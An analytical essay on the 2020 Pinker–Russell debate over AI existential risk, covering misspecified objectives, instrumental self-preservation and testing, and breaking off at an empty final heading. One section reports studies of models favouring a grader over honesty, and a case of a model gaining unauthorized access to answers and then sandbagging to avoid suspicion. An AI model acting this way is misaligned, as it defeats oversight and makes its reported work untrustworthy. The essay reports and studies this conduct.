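# The 2020 debate between Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on existential risk from AI

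## What was the debate, and what did Pinker and Russell agree on?

In June 2020 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Stuart Russell talked about artificial intelligence (AI) for nearly two hours on a podcast, and spent about the last forty minutes arguing over whether it could end humanity. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the episode on 15 June on its AI Alignment Podcast, which Lucas Perry hosted. Pinker, a Harvard professor who studies language and vision, wrote *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a long argument that human life has been getting better. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig.

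Pinker and Russell didn't get to existential risk until an hour and ten minutes into the debate. They first discussed the intellectual history of AI, then spent almost half an hour on how machine intelligence differs from human intelligence, and then discussed how AI would change society, including its effects on drudgery and weapons.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe for humanity. A superintelligence is an AI system that makes better decisions than humans across nearly all real-world tasks. Pinker doubted that the concept of superintelligence made sense. Russell thought it was loose but usable, just as people can sensibly call humans more intelligent than chimpanzees even though chimpanzees have better short-term memory.

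### How the dispute began

The disagreement was already several years old in 2020. In 2014, Pinker wrote on the website Edge that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He made the same argument on a panel with the mathematician Olle Häggström in Brussels in October 2017. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, Häggström (2019) says Pinker did so minutes after Häggström had explained the usual answer, which distinguishes a machine's final goals from the intermediate goals that serve them.

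*Enlightenment Now* brought the argument to a much larger audience. In *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an adaptation from the book in Popular Science, Pinker wrote that most AI experts "aren't losing sleep" over the prospect of machines subjugating people. The book listed some of these experts, including Russell, as "publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatened an existential catastrophe.

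This was a mistake. In *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, an essay for Salon, Torres (2019) likened it to calling Darwin a creationist. Émile P. Torres, who studies threats to human survival and published at the time as Phil Torres, had also asked Russell about the passage. Russell replied by email that he had seen it and that "it's an incorrect characterization".

Pinker defended the listing a few days later in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Pinker conceded that Russell worried about badly designed systems. But in the same article, Russell had written that "there are reasons for optimism" and had listed five ways the risks would be managed. To Pinker, this showed that the fears were ill-conceived to begin with. He accused Russell of a "two-step" of first imagining an outlandish technology without safeguards and then announcing that it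 needs them.

The defence does not justify the list, because someone who is hopeful about solving a problem still thinks there is a problem. Russell had said publicly that there was one well before the book came out. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, asked readers to support work on a danger that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had described in 1960 and that nobody had yet removed. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Russell warning of "perhaps even species-ending problems". The confusion may have come from a remark of Russell's that Pinker was fond of, that civil engineers do not talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but just call it building bridges. Pinker took this as a description of how engineers already work, but Russell, judging by everything else he wrote, meant that AI researchers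 ought to work this way and did not.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* followed in October 2019. In a chapter on the sceptics, Russell (2019) addresses Pinker by name on three points: the alpha-male remark, the relation between intelligence and goals, and Pinker's trust in "the culture of safety in advanced societies". The quoted phrase comes from Pinker (2019), *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. According to Russell, Pinker concluded from this culture that it was "inappropriate and counterproductive" to call attention to the risks. Pinker did not go quite that far in the essay. He complained that prophets of AI disaster ignore a century of falling accident rates and imagine engineers one day handing control of the world to untested machines. Each man had therefore misstated the other's position in print, though Pinker's error was worse because it put Russell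 on the wrong side.

### Reason serves goals it does not choose

Given this history, the first hour of the episode is surprisingly friendly. Asked where AI came from, Pinker began with Thomas Hobbes, who held in the seventeenth century that reasoning is a kind of calculation. Pinker traced two later styles of AI to the Enlightenment. David Hume explained thought by the association of ideas, much as a neural network generalizes from similar examples, while Leibniz explained it by the mechanical manipulation of symbols. Russell went back to Aristotle, who observed that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Pascal, Bernoulli and others later added probability and utility (a number for how much a person values an outcome), but they too took the values as given.

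John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea its modern form in the 1940s. Their theory begins with an agent's preferences and asks chiefly that they be consistent. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Holding C, this person will pay a little to swap it for B, a little more to swap B for A, and more again to swap A for C, and so ends up poorer with the thing they started with. If an agent's preferences contain no such circles and meet a few further conditions, its choices fit a simple rule. It picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

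EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

Here P is the probability of each outcome if the agent does *a*, and U is the utility of that outcome. The rule doesn't restrict what U may reward. Pinker pointed out that it can include other people's happiness, so those who read von Neumann and Morgenstern as recommending selfishness have misread them. Russell pointed out that other fields also leave the function unspecified. Control engineers minimize a cost function and statisticians a loss function, but both say little about where the function should come from. The AI counterpart is the objective, which is the goal or ranking of possible outcomes that a system acts to satisfy. Russell uses the term "standard model" for building a machine to optimize a fixed objective, and his warnings are about this practice.

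Both men therefore accepted what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Pinker called the term a "fancy-schmancy way of referring to Hume's distinction". Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) gives the example that making a self-driving car better at driving will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

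Pinker and Russell drew different conclusions from the thesis. Pinker concluded that a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, because the human appetite for dominance came from natural selection and has nothing to do with intelligence itself. Russell concluded that a very intelligent machine need not want what people want. Both conclusions follow from the thesis, and they are compatible. Much of the later argument is about which of them matters more for the machines that people will actually build.

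Each man also added a complication. Pinker thought that reason leads some way towards morality. If I have to persuade other people, and my interests depend on how they treat me, I can't insist that only my interests count, because "me" and "you" are interchangeable in an argument. That may well be right about people, but it is less reassuring about a machine that doesn't depend on how anyone treats it, and Pinker did not claim otherwise. Russell's complication was that human preferences change. An agent that cares about its present goals has no obvious reason to acquire new ones, because its future self would then stop pursuing what it wants now. Yet people do acquire new goals as they grow up, and Russell thought researchers would have to understand how before they could get the goals of machines right.

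### What they thought deep learning lacked

The two agreed even more warmly about the state of the technology. Deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on examples, had dominated AI since 2012. Its rival was the older symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit statements and rules. Russell admitted that deep learning's success had surprised the field, since few people would have guessed that one could simply train a network a thousand layers deep and 20,000 units wide, about 20 million units in all. He expected another decade of progress from the method even without new ideas. But he compared it to group theory, a fine branch of mathematics but not the whole subject, and predicted that researchers would "hit a wall" unless they brought the rest of AI back in.

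Pinker thought neural networks had already hit a limit. He said that when someone asks a phone assistant for digital music players without a camera, it lists music players and discusses their cameras. He had been making this sort of objection for thirty years. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, he and several colleagues argued that a network that can only associate features with features could not properly handle even the English plural or past tense. In *Steven Pinker*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had also said that the "sheer size of a neural network is not enough" to give it structure and knowledge.

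Their main evidence was how much data the networks needed. Russell recalled a class at Stanford in the 1980s where someone asked the psychologist Gordon Bower how many examples a person needs to learn a concept. Bower answered that it takes one, sometimes two. A child who has seen a single crude drawing of a giraffe in a picture book can recognize giraffes for life. A deep learning system needed thousands or millions of pictures, and it often learned to recognize the background instead of the animal.

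Russell's explanation was prior knowledge. Information theory implies that nobody can learn reliably from one example without a great deal of it. The child already knows that the world contains things, that an animal is separate from the scene behind it, and that an animal's owner has no bearing on its species. The network has no prior information about what it is predicting. Russell imagined someone training a perfect predictor of "predicate P1279A", which would be useless to that person because P1279A connects to nothing else they know.

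Russell made the point more technically with the board game Go. In a language that can express "for every square", one short rule covers the capture of surrounded pieces. A plain circuit can't express "for every square", so it needs 361 copies of the rule, one for each position, and has to learn each copy separately. Engineers get around this in image recognition by forcing a network to use the same weights at every position. Russell called that "a kind of cheating" and doubted that the brain could do it.

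Pinker took the argument from data furthest. He said that the kind of superintelligent system people imagine, one that cures cancer or brings peace to the Middle East, would need "60 million other diseases and their cures" to learn from, and no such collection exists.

Pinker and Russell differed on smaller points, such as how much knowledge is innate. Pinker was inclined to think that children are born with some concepts, such as those of a physical object and of a mind with beliefs and desires. Russell replied that learning could require knowledge without much of that knowledge being innate. Both defended the idea that the mind uses symbols against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who had compared symbols in the mind to the luminiferous aether, which physicists once wrongly thought carried light. Pinker cited Hinton's own 1979 experiment in response. People asked to imagine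 a cube balanced on one corner and point to its other corners usually miss some. If the experimenter describes the same shape as two tripods joined by a zigzag ring, they find them all. What people can picture depends on how the shape is described, which looks very much like thinking with symbols.

### The forecasts, and what happened

Before making predictions, Pinker cautioned that even the best forecasters studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock do about as well as chance when predicting more than five years ahead. He said the future depends on how people react to a technology, and then on how they react to one another's reactions. He thought it safe to say that machines would take over a good deal of physical work, such as stocking shelves and driving trucks. He thought it impossible to predict whether they would replace people in diplomacy or in testing scientific hypotheses.

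Russell made more definite predictions. Machines had gained crude vision in the 2010s, and he expected them to gain language in the 2020s, "at least in a simplified sense". He thought this would come from combining deep learning with symbolic methods and with probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes a model of uncertain events and the computer uses observations to infer what probably caused them. He expected such systems to take over most call-centre work and make digital assistants useful. An assistant that reads "Johnny's in the hospital with a broken arm", for example, needs to know whether Johnny is the user's son or cat. Russell was "reasonably confident" that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the century, which made him more cautious than most of his colleagues, who tended to say the middle of the century. He thought it would require major breakthroughs, and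 said "I just smile" of being told that deep learning systems would surpass humans once someone made them a thousand times larger.

He was right that AI would master language, but mostly wrong about how. The systems that did so were large neural networks trained on text, and they showed little sign of the probabilistic programming he had in mind. OpenAI had published its paper on one of them, GPT-3, on 28 May 2020, eighteen days before the episode appeared. GPT-3 could often do a new task when given a few examples in its instructions. Neither man mentioned it, and they may have recorded their conversation before the paper came out.

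By late 2026 AI had gone far beyond simplified language. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million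 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

This is hard to reconcile with Pinker's point about 60 million diseases, because there are not millions of conjectures like Riemann's, with proofs, for Claude to have learned from. Pinker had assumed that a network can learn only from pairs of questions and correct answers, and in his 2019 essay he wrote that such systems were limited to problems in which "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary". Since then, developers have done more than make models larger. With reinforcement learning, they reward a model when its attempt at a problem succeeds, which requires a way to check answers rather than a stock of worked solutions. The models also write out intermediate steps before answering,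 and use tools such as search engines and programs that run code.

A weaker form of his objection still holds, because it is less clear how far the progress carries over to problems with slow or disputed feedback. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but a peace settlement may take decades to fail. METR's longest task lengths come from work with checkable answers, although METR also reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

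Russell's doubts have fared better, but only in part. He could fairly say that size alone did not produce the current systems. These systems also make wide use of symbols, writing programs and formal proofs that conventional software then runs or checks. But this is not quite the combination of neural networks with explicit knowledge and reasoning that he was asking for, because the networks mostly learned to produce the knowledge and reasoning themselves, rather than having researchers build them in alongside by hand.

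The argument about prior knowledge has also held up only in part. Russell was right that learning from one example requires a great deal of prior knowledge, but training on an enormous body of text can supply much of it. Russell had described this possibility in the debate. He said deep learning researchers would probably answer that a network builds up useful features over years of experience, which make the next concept easier to learn, and he added that "there's probably some truth in that too". The contrast with the child still holds for the initial training, which uses far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But it was a poor guide to what the machines would be able to do after that training.

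The question of superintelligence is still unsettled. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That forecast may prove too early, but Russell's "end of this century" now looks late. Pinker's rule about five years has held up rather better than both men's confident prediction of a wall.

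## Would a highly capable AI do harm that nobody intended?

When the conversation turned to existential risk, Pinker objected first to the word "superintelligence". He said in the Future of Life Institute episode that in many discussions one could replace it with "magic" or "miracle" and the sentence would read the same. In his view, people imagine an AI that cures cancer or ends war in the Middle East without explaining what its intelligence would consist of or what would count as a solution. He also doubted that anyone could compare a squirrel or an octopus with a human and then imagine "even more of that".

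Russell agreed that intelligence has no single scale, but he didn't think the idea of superhuman AI needed one. He started with the board game Go, in which machines already make better decisions than people, and asked what makes it easy. A Go player sees everything that matters, knows all the rules, and has a couple of hundred legal moves in a game that lasts a couple of hundred turns. In the real world, much is hidden and people have to learn the rules as they act. A person has about 600 muscles and could move each of them perhaps ten times a second, so a plan lasting several years involves trillions of elementary actions. AI researchers try to remove the simplifying conditions found in Go while keeping the quality of the decisions. A machine that stayed superhuman without any of those conditions would leave a human general or chief executive as helpless against it as Go players are against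 machines now. Russell called this conceivable but deliberately didn't call it plausible.

The trillions of actions are less of an obstacle than they sound, because nobody plans at that level. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell estimated that a trip to a conference takes about 1.3 billion physical actions, though the traveller thinks only "book a flight" and "take a taxi". Machines could not find such abstract steps for themselves, and he counted this among the two or three big problems to solve before human-level AI. AI models now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so much of that problem seems to have been solved, at least for work on a computer.

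Russell's account shows that the idea of superintelligence is not empty, but it doesn't show that researchers can remove every restriction. Pinker later made a stronger objection on this point, arguing that people react chaotically and that learning about the physical world takes experiments, which a machine cannot hurry. The complexity that stops engineers from foreseeing everything a machine might do also stops the machine from foreseeing everything people might do. Russell conceded that no system could predict the next hundred years in detail. This is a good reason to distrust stories in which every step of a machine's plan works the first time, but a machine could do enormous damage with much less foresight.

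### Power as a means

Pinker next addressed the fear that intelligent machines would want to dominate people, as European colonists subjugated indigenous peoples. He objected that the human desire to dominate came from natural selection, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine.

Russell replied that he knew of no serious thinker who believed in such an appetite. He defended an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Whatever goals a powerful optimizer has, it will achieve them better with more computing power and other resources, and it will rarely achieve them if someone switches it off. Researchers call acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown instrumental subgoals, meaning aims that are useful for almost any goal.

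Pinker had already considered the point about survival and called it fallacious. He noted that his iPhone takes no steps to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution shaped it to protect the colony. These examples refute the claim that every complex system must preserve itself at any cost, but they don't answer Omohundro's argument. The iPhone doesn't plan, so it can't work out that it has to keep working to make calls. The bee fits the argument rather well, since it gives up its life only when that serves the colony.

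Pinker's remark about customers is stronger. An engineer could program a phone to whine and disobey as its battery ran down, he said, but "We wouldn't buy one." Buyers do reject products when they can see them behaving badly. The incentive for self-preservation also depends on the task. A machine with an hour to summarize a document would gain almost nothing from acquiring more computers, but one told to raise a company's profits for thirty years could gain a great deal. So Omohundro's argument applies even without an evolved drive, but only to machines that plan far ahead and have the means to carry out their plans. Russell himself says in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* that a machine should keep itself in working order "because its existence is beneficial to humans".

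### One goal or many

The main disagreement was about collateral damage. In the best-known story, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns all available matter into them, including human bodies. In another, which Pinker took from Russell's own book, a machine told to cure cancer gives people tumours so that it can experiment on them. In a third, a machine that controls the water level behind a dam floods a town. Pinker at first thought some of these stories were spoofs.

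Pinker thought the stories of catastrophe were self-refuting, because even stupid artefacts are designed with more than one goal in mind. A car has to get from A to B, but it also has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. For the catastrophe to happen, he argued, engineers would have to give an untested machine one sketchy goal and control of the planet's infrastructure. The machine would then have to pursue that goal regardless of everything else, and he thought such a machine would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

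This last step is hard to reconcile with the distinction between intelligence and goals that Pinker had just endorsed. If intelligence does not determine goals, a machine could understand that people object to tumours and still give them tumours. Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as people would wish. That complaint does not refute Pinker's point about the engineers, which concerns what people would be foolish enough to build.

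Russell replied that the number of goals is a "red herring". Uber's algorithms already weigh several goals when they get a passenger to the airport. A machine with many goals has to trade them off, which gives it a single ranking of possible futures, just as a utility function with a thousand terms is still one function. He thought the danger came from whatever the ranking omits. People list schools and hospitals among the things that matter, because they argue about them, but they never list the colour of the sky. Yet many would be upset if someone turned it orange with pink stripes. Russell had made this point mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can alter, the system will often set the others "to extreme values". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports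 his view that designers cannot include and correctly weight every goal and exception, or even know what the right ones are.

Pinker was not persuaded and repeated that the scare stories all involve a single goal. He had described Russell's worry the same way in a 2019 email posted on Why Evolution Is True. He thought that no system carries zero risk of every possible mishap, and that someone who keeps imagining less likely ones will reach risks that are "potentially infinitesimal". Instead of machines that rank futures and pursue the best one by any means, he proposed building "tools that solve specific problems". Russell answered that the stories serve to rule out easy solutions. He argued that nobody calls the philosopher G. E. Moore naive for objecting to the theory that the right action is whatever maximizes pleasure, and that the same objection is just as serious when the pleasure-maximizer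 is a machine.

Pinker's car example supports both Russell's argument and his own. Cars had been on the roads for more than half a century before catalytic converters became standard, because designers did not have to account for what exhaust did to the air. Once regulators made them account for it, the converters worked.

### How much does an omission cost?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a mathematical answer in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, written at the Berkeley centre that Russell founded. In their model, a person values several goods, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. All the goods compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. They prove that if the machine pushes its objective as high as it can and settles there, every omitted good ends up at its lowest level. If an omitted good were above that level, the machine could still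 trade a little of it for more of a good in its objective.

Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that someone has 12 units to share among three goods, *a*, *b* and *c*. They value the goods at √*a* + √*b* + √*c*, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The machine's designer forgets *c*, so the machine maximizes √*a* + √*b*.

| Split (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Machine's objective | True value |
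|---|---|---|
| Starting point (3, 3, 6) | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| Machine's choice (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Best split (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 |

The machine raises its own score by about 41% but lowers the true value by about 17%, so the person is worse off even though the machine has done its job perfectly.

The size of the loss depends on details that Russell passed over. If the list has ten goods and the designer forgets an eleventh, the machine's choice is only about 5% worse than the best split, which many people would accept. But if the true value is the product of the goods, nothing can make up for a missing one, and the loss is total however long the list. Breathable air is irreplaceable in this way, but the colour of the sky probably isn't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns unlimited losses, which require, roughly, that moving the world too far in any direction makes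 it impossible or undesirable, and that an omitted good can fall low enough. In the illustration, *c* cannot fall below zero, which caps the damage.

When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content, the true value rises at first and falls only as the system keeps optimizing. They also show that people can keep gaining if they regularly update the objective, provided the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates.

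Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask instead how much an objective would have to contain for an extremely capable machine to pursue it safely. They consider fixed objectives that score only outcomes, and prove a lower bound of this form:

information about people's preferences ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*

Here *D* measures the gap between the lowest acceptable value and what people could expect from a machine maximizing an arbitrary objective, and *p* is the highest chance that a capable machine could bring about any one exact outcome. Because any exact outcome is usually out of reach, *p* is tiny and the bound is huge. The designer has to describe enough safe outcomes that the machine can reach at least one. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a software agent, a single outcome might take terabytes to describe, and the designer might need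 millions or billions of them.

That estimate depends on a strong assumption. In the main proof, learning how people value one outcome reveals nothing about how they value any other, and a second version allows generalization only within clusters of similar outcomes. Real values are much more closely related than this. Anyone who knows that people don't want lead in their water can guess how they feel about mercury. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalization is unlikely to solve the designer's problem, but language models have learned a great deal from ordinary text about what people want. The theorem states Russell's worry precisely but doesn't show that real systems meet its conditions.

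The paper also supports Pinker. Most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and designers can usually patch a loophole once they find it. Under the same conditions, an incompetent machine is harmless, and one with the right limits on its capability leaves people better off than they would be without it. Pinker's specific tools would have such limits. But limits also reduce what a machine can achieve, so developers have a reason to loosen them.

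Russell's argument holds only if a machine can push something essential to a disastrous level before anyone corrects it. Pinker's depends on people either keeping machines limited or noticing what they left out of a machine's objective in time to fix it.

### Would testing catch it?

Pinker expected engineers to notice such harm. He said they should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. He again quoted Russell's remark about bridges, and concluded that an AI that avoids idiotic blunders is simply AI and needs no "extra safeguards".

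Russell had once given this view some support. In the 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, he imagined a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat. He said one or two such incidents would put people off buying robots, so companies have "a huge economic incentive to get it right". But he did not know whether values good enough for that robot would still be good enough for a far more intelligent machine.

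In the debate Russell was more doubtful. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations in the 1990s and still missed a fault in how it did division (Russell said multiplication). Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, would have found the fault. A proof about an AI system would be much harder, because it would have to cover the machine and the world together. Engineers can produce such proofs for a few simple control systems. To get the same confidence from tests, they would have to simulate the whole world and every way the machine might use it.

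The Pentium is a weak example for Russell, because Intel replaced the chips and nothing terrible followed. He gave a better one in his closing statement. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had told him that only someone extremely stupid would give a powerful system an incorrect objective and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like optimizing click-through, the rate at which users click on what they see. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago. Russell asked why, and LeCun answered, "Oh, because it was the incorrect objective." The exchange is good evidence against the view that clever companies don't make such mistakes. But Facebook also found its mistake and corrected it, as Pinker would expect.

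Russell had earlier used the fossil fuel industry as another example, which he borrowed from the inventor Danny Hillis. On this view, a corporation resembles an algorithm that maximizes a stream of profits, with people as its parts. The industry pursued a badly designed objective and outwitted the rest of humanity, although some people had warned about the danger a century ago. Pinker offered a simpler explanation, that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

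Pinker's explanation is better history because it doesn't require a superintelligent corporation and recognizes that customers share responsibility. But in economics, a good left out of the objective shows up as damage that nobody pays for. The example also shows that noticing a bad objective is not always enough to correct it, because an industry can become so rich and useful that correction is very hard. The comparison doesn't settle whether a machine could do the same.

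### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposed that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. In *Human Compatible* he had set out three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of evidence about them. One technique for learning these preferences is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. For example, a robot that sees someone get out of bed, make coffee and then look happy should learn that the person likes coffee in the morning.

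The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the owner can first veto a bad plan, the average is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the machine does better to wait. A machine that assigned a 100% chance to the plan being worth 10 would gain nothing by waiting. The calculation assumes that the owner judges the plan correctly and that asking has no downside.

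Russell admitted that changes in people's preferences pose a serious difficulty. A machine that aims to satisfy those preferences could do so by making people easier to satisfy. Forbidding all influence won't work, because anything the machine does will affect people's preferences a little. Someone has to distinguish reasonable from unreasonable influence, and Russell said nobody knows how. Pinker granted that optimizing a ranking of futures by any available means would be a bad framework for AI. He saw this as another reason to build tools, whereas Russell saw it as a reason to change the framework.

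### Goals learned in training

Both men mostly talked as if a machine has the objective its designers give it, which is not quite true of today's language models. Developers choose what to reward during training, and the model acquires whatever habits and aims earn the reward, which may not be the ones the developers intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for one such aim, pleasing the grader, which is the automated process that scores a model's work. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned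 the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, which suggests that training made the grader's preferences in particular matter more. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

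These results weaken Pinker's claim that an artefact has only the goals its makers design into it. Training resembles natural selection in that it keeps whatever succeeds. It did not produce a desire to dominate, but it did produce an aim, pleasing a grader, that could conflict with what the developers wanted. The finding is also a problem for Russell's proposal, because rewarding a model for deferring to people may produce one that defers only when it predicts that deferring will be rewarded. In Pinker's favour, the harm was a broken promise in an experiment, and the researchers found the tendency by testing, much as he recommends.

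Ordinary tests are poor at detecting a model that wants to please its grader, because as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, the model behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues also saw models recognize an experiment as a test and choose the users' preference because they expected graders to reward it. They cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Tests also missed a fault in the Pentium, but the chip could not deliberately hide it. To distinguish the two kinds of model, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader and measured how much their behaviour changed in response.

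## Does the risk deserve research effort now?

Pinker objected that harm from AI might be very unlikely, that research to prevent it might achieve nothing, and that warnings might frighten people away from a useful technology. These objections could justify working on other things even if everything Russell said about bad objectives is true. Russell replied that people would lose the benefits of AI if nobody dealt with the risks.

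### What both hoped for

Pinker and Russell both expected enormous benefits from AI. In the Future of Life Institute episode, Pinker looked forward to machines that would mine coal, pick fruit and make beds. Robots that could lift old people onto the toilet would let more of them live at home instead of in nursing homes. Affordable self-driving cars could prevent many of the 1.25 million road deaths each year. He thought that supporting people who lost their jobs was a minor problem compared with these gains.

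Russell called safer cars and fewer medical errors "a tiny, tiny footnote". For most of history, he said, people with power have used everybody else as robots, in armies, fields and factories, and machines could end that. He also hoped for "everything as a service", in which people could get almost anything as easily as they now book a flight. Two hundred years ago, he said, going to Australia was a billion-dollar expedition with an 80% chance of death. He greatly exaggerated, since ships were already taking settlers to Sydney in a few months. If machines replaced the human labour in building a railway or training a surgeon, poor countries could afford those too, including some African countries that spend less than $10 per person a year on health.

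Russell dismissed the argument, which he attributed to Mark Zuckerberg among others, that anyone worried about AI must be against safer cars. He compared it to saying that a nuclear engineer who worries about a meltdown is against electricity.

Pinker and Russell also discussed harms that AI was already causing. Russell mentioned an Amazon hiring algorithm that rejected applicants whose CVs contained the word "women's". Pinker replied that human judgement is a low bar, because people are so biased that even a simple formula often does better. He added that when a system repeats past inequities, the problem is that "we've given it the wrong goal", not that the system is too stupid. Pinker was applying Russell's complaint about objectives to the kind of system that companies actually build.

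### Weapons that need no soldiers

Russell was especially worried about autonomous weapons. He described a small drone that the Turkish company STM advertised as able to track and attack people on its own, using face recognition. Pinker thought it unfair to compare such weapons with an idealized present, since artillery, bombing and tank battles have killed millions of people and smarter weapons might kill fewer.

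Russell saw some truth in this, but he worried about how few people it would take to kill a great many. There are at least 100 million Kalashnikov rifles in private hands, but each needs someone to carry it. He estimated that an army of a million soldiers needs another ten million people to feed, train and transport it. Autonomous weapons need no supervision, so a small group could launch millions of them and choose what kind of people to kill.

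Russell's arithmetic was careless. He said that one truckload of weapons could kill a million people, but allowed that only one weapon in four might find its target. Killing a million people would then take four million weapons, and each would have to be about the size of a tablespoon of water for them all to fit in a 40-foot shipping container. At a litre each, they would fill about 60 containers. His argument still holds, because 60 truck drivers are far fewer people than an army. Pinker compared how armies would fight with better weapons, but didn't address what a small group could do with them.

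None of this requires superintelligence or a misspecified objective, because the weapons would be doing what their owners wanted. They are a good reason to worry about AI, but they aren't evidence about whether a machine might destroy humanity by accident.

### Tiny chances and vast harms

Pinker objected to an argument he had found among people who study existential risk. They reason that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, so even a minute chance of it outweighs more ordinary problems. Pinker answered that this argument applies to any disaster that is not logically impossible, and asked whether we should take steps to prevent the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils that will nibble everyone ...".

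The calculation multiplies the chance of extinction by the number of lives at stake. The figures below are only illustrations, and the first three rows assume that 10¹⁶ people would otherwise live in the future.

| Chance of extinction | Lives counted | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 trillion | 10¹⁶ future people | 1 thousand |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10¹⁶ future people | 1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10¹⁶ future people | 1 billion |
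| 1 in 100 | 8 billion people now alive | 80 million |

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between the first three chances, yet the answer changes a millionfold across them. Pinker's objection is right about such cases, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", but it doesn't apply to the last row, which counts only people already alive. The 1% estimate might still be wrong, but people can argue about it as they argue about the chance of a pandemic or a nuclear war.

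Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, Pinker would surely want to ask whether that was wise. This is a fair answer, because companies are trying to build very powerful AI and nobody is trying to build the gerbils. It shows that AI is more than an imagined danger, though not how likely a catastrophe is.

The value of research also depends on how much it can reduce the risk. Suppose that a thousand researchers could reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. On average, that would save 800,000 of the people now alive, or 800 per researcher. Pinker feared that the research might be "a fruitless pursuit". If it were, it would save nobody however large the risk was, so arguing that the risk is higher doesn't address his concern.

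The dispute is therefore mostly about the size of the probability, and here the two were closer than they sounded. Russell did not think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He compared himself and Pinker to people who both expect sunny weather tomorrow but disagree on how to make sure of it. He was optimistic because he expected early warnings and thought people would respond by restricting further development or by learning how to make AI provably safe. His forecast depends on people doing this work, so it is a poor reason to neglect the work.

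### What AI experts think

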